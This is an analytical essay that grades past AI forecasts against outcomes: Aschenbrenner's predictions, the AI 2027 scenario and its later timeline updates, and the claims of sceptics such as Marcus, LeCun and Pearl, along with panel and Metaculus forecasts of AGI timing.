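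Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" can't be judged yet, and because it gives no probability, even a 2027 without AGI would not quite refute it. His narrower predictions are easier to check. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that credits him with four: that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that traditional software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Witt judges that all four have happened.

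The first three predictions Witt lists show that Aschenbrenner understood the industry, but they have little to do with whether scale produces intelligence. The fourth is relevant to that question but vague. The best models now excel at research mathematics but still fall short on ordinary office work. Witt also lists only successes, and a proper assessment would have to count every prediction in Aschenbrenner's essay.

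Aschenbrenner's latest predictions are more specific. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, he told his fund's investors in November 2026 that the next year would bring three years' worth of progress. He expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research work by November 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI to take in more than $1 trillion combined that year.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming at the leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot, since a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, could easily have a median in the 2030s. Eli Lifland,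 one of the scenario's writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail.

The scenario is detailed enough to test long before 2027 ends. In early 2026 its writers compared its first predictions with events and reported the results in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
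|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. The SWE-bench record, for instance, rose from 72% by 2.5 points instead of the 13 the scenario predicted. They averaged over categories of prediction and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. A plain average over the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule.

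Their score for time horizons depends on which of their forecasts is used. The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error. The second comparison is fairer because readers saw that graph. According to a reply in a discussion at Second Thoughts, another low score, for how much AI speeds up research, mostly reflects a revised estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

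A note from July 2026 put the pace nearer 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Faster progress may not explain all of the rise, because by then they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also recorded clear misses. The Chinese government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and American companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario described. They had estimated that Chinese models would be about six months behind, and the measured gap was seven months.

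Small differences in pace change the dates considerably. At 65% of the scenario's speed, full automation of programming would come in late 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence around mid-2029. At 75%, full automation of programming would come in mid-2027.

### Medians that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also publishes its members' individual forecasts. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had grown faster than either expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need,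 from three years to one.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

In November the group made a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without it. Such a company could presumably do without its programmers too, so the forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

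Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. So the group, often accused of exaggeration, had underestimated the effect by its own measure. But Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from publication. The group's new estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, and because they all rely on the same few months of data, their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed the change of direction but still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

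Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that companies go as fast as the technology allows. If companies deliberately slow down, a missed date will not count against the forecast.

Data from inside AI companies, however, suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. With a doubling time of four months, it should have doubled over that period. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

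In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be 4 times longer. He also estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and he did not see that gap growing quickly. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 240-hour tasks that are easy to check, but only 4- to 6-hour tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A forecast that doesn't specify the kind of task could be right or badly wrong about the same model, depending on which tasks are used to test it.

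### Forecasts that came too early

Other enthusiasts gave dates that have passed. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such claims, rates this mostly false. It also records a forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

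That second forecaster may have been wrong about the date by only about a year. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, the forecast was far more wrong about timing than about what such systems could do.

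Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to specify what would prove it true or false. Its writer gave Anthropic some credit for committing to a prediction, wished it had also made predictions for the years before then, and thought the forecast was unlikely to come true.

### Marcus and the wall

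Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He argued in it that predicting words better is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need, and that scaling laws are observations that "might not hold forever". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reprints the essay's two central paragraphs.

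Both claims were hard to refute. Checking the first requires an agreed test of comprehension, and the second said only "might", so no result could refute it. The title made a stronger claim, which was wrong on its ordinary reading. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was a large advance, mostly through scale, and models have kept improving since.

By February 2025 his criticism was narrower. He wrote that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. This was true, but most of the dates by which enthusiasts had predicted AGI had not yet passed. He pointed out that Grok 3 still made basic errors, although xAI had trained it with 15 times the compute of its predecessor. He accepted that longer reasoning would help with mathematics and code, where developers can generate large amounts of checked data, but doubted that it would work well in the open-ended world.

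That last prediction has been much more accurate than the title. Progress since then has been fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and results from real office and research work have been weaker. His suggestion that the industry had run out of large advances was less accurate, since reasoning models brought one that same year.

Marcus also told readers to "expect a major correction, possibly soon". Some technology shares did fall steeply in July 2026. Mint reported that the holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia dropped by 55 to 65% that month. But "possibly soon" sets no deadline, so almost any fall in the market could count. His larger claim, that many AI companies will never earn back what they have invested, remains open.

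In May 2026, Marcus judged that Claude Mythos's results were not far off the existing trend. He may be right, but his opponents had predicted that the trend would continue.

### Things models would never do

Yann LeCun made an unusually clear prediction in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year and a half, chatbots were answering this question correctly. LeCun had underestimated either what people write down or what a model can work out from it. The question is now a much weaker test, because transcripts of the interview are online.

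Pearl's 2018 claim that such systems could not get beyond association failed in a similar way, as he conceded in 2023. He still expected ChatGPT to have to start afresh on a version of his riflemen puzzle about inoculation, so a model that solved that version unaided would be evidence against his view. Later models have shown some ability to transfer causal reasoning to new subjects. They solve many causal puzzles about invented systems, but they still do better when the subject is familiar.

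In late 2025, one sceptic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. The sceptic argued that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to play the computer game StarCraft II at a high level, at least 2,500 times as much as a professional player. The sceptic argued that more scale would not close that gap.

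Such an extreme probability carries a large risk for a small reward. Suppose someone else gives AGI by 2032 a 50% chance. If AGI has not arrived by then, the sceptic's forecast will have been about twice as good (0.999 against 0.5). If it has, the other forecast will have been at least 500 times as good (0.5 against 0.001).

The sceptic also claimed that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and might not do so even with a million times more data and compute. This claim could be tested before 2033, and the new mathematical proofs contradicted its second part within a year, without anything like that increase. The point about slow learning is harder to settle. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person, but only after training on far more material than any person could read.

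*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is another sceptic's list, written in reply to *AI 2027*. Its predictions are for the end of 2027, and one is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's study of Anthropic is already some evidence against that prediction, though much depends on what "meaningfully" means.

### Panels, benchmarks and definitions

The accuracy of larger groups has varied with who was forecasting and what they were forecasting. In 2025, respondents to a survey on AI progress expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasters as overshooting, but advises them as a group not to change their views much as a result.

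Over a longer period, most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress to October 2026. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. He says he underestimated progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

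That finding is compatible with the panel's median year of 2050 for AGI (if it arrives before 2100), because the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a few that are hard to automate could delay the date for decades. If there were 100 such occupations, and AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each by a certain year, its chance of having mastered all of them by then would be 37%. Epoch AI also points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about when AGI will come, because one of them thinks benchmarks measure less of what matters.

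The median forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, even though models improved rapidly on most tests in that period. The question requires one system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car when given suitable hardware, and do well on written and programming tests. Progress on the written and programming tests does not bring the date closer if forecasters expect the car assembly to come last. The median wait also stayed at roughly six years, so forecasters seem to have learned little in the meantime that changed their minds.

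Some of the disagreement is about what will happen, not just about definitions. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would meet most of the institute's definition, which sets a lower human standard, unless it cost too much to run. By 2030, one group's forecast should look clearly better than the other's.

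### What the scores leave untested

These results are a reason to trust people who extend trends somewhat more than people who announce that progress has stopped. They are also a reason to expect transformation somewhat later than any forecast date, especially one from an AI company. They are much weaker evidence about causal knowledge, because revenue, spending and SWE-bench scores can all rise without a model having discovered a cause that nobody had recorded. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be new knowledge, but mathematicians can find one without intervening on anything.

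AI's own forecasting record bears more directly on the dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if that party won. This seemed to be partly because the AI misinterpreted the questions, a problem that better models might not have.

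Even a perfect conditional forecast describes what Pearl calls seeing, not doing. If voters turn to a certain party mainly when the economy is already failing, crashes will be more common after its victories even if its policies make them less likely. A forecast of what the victory itself would cause is hard to score because each election happens only once. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI's conditional forecasts were still worse than those of top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should measure the gap within months.
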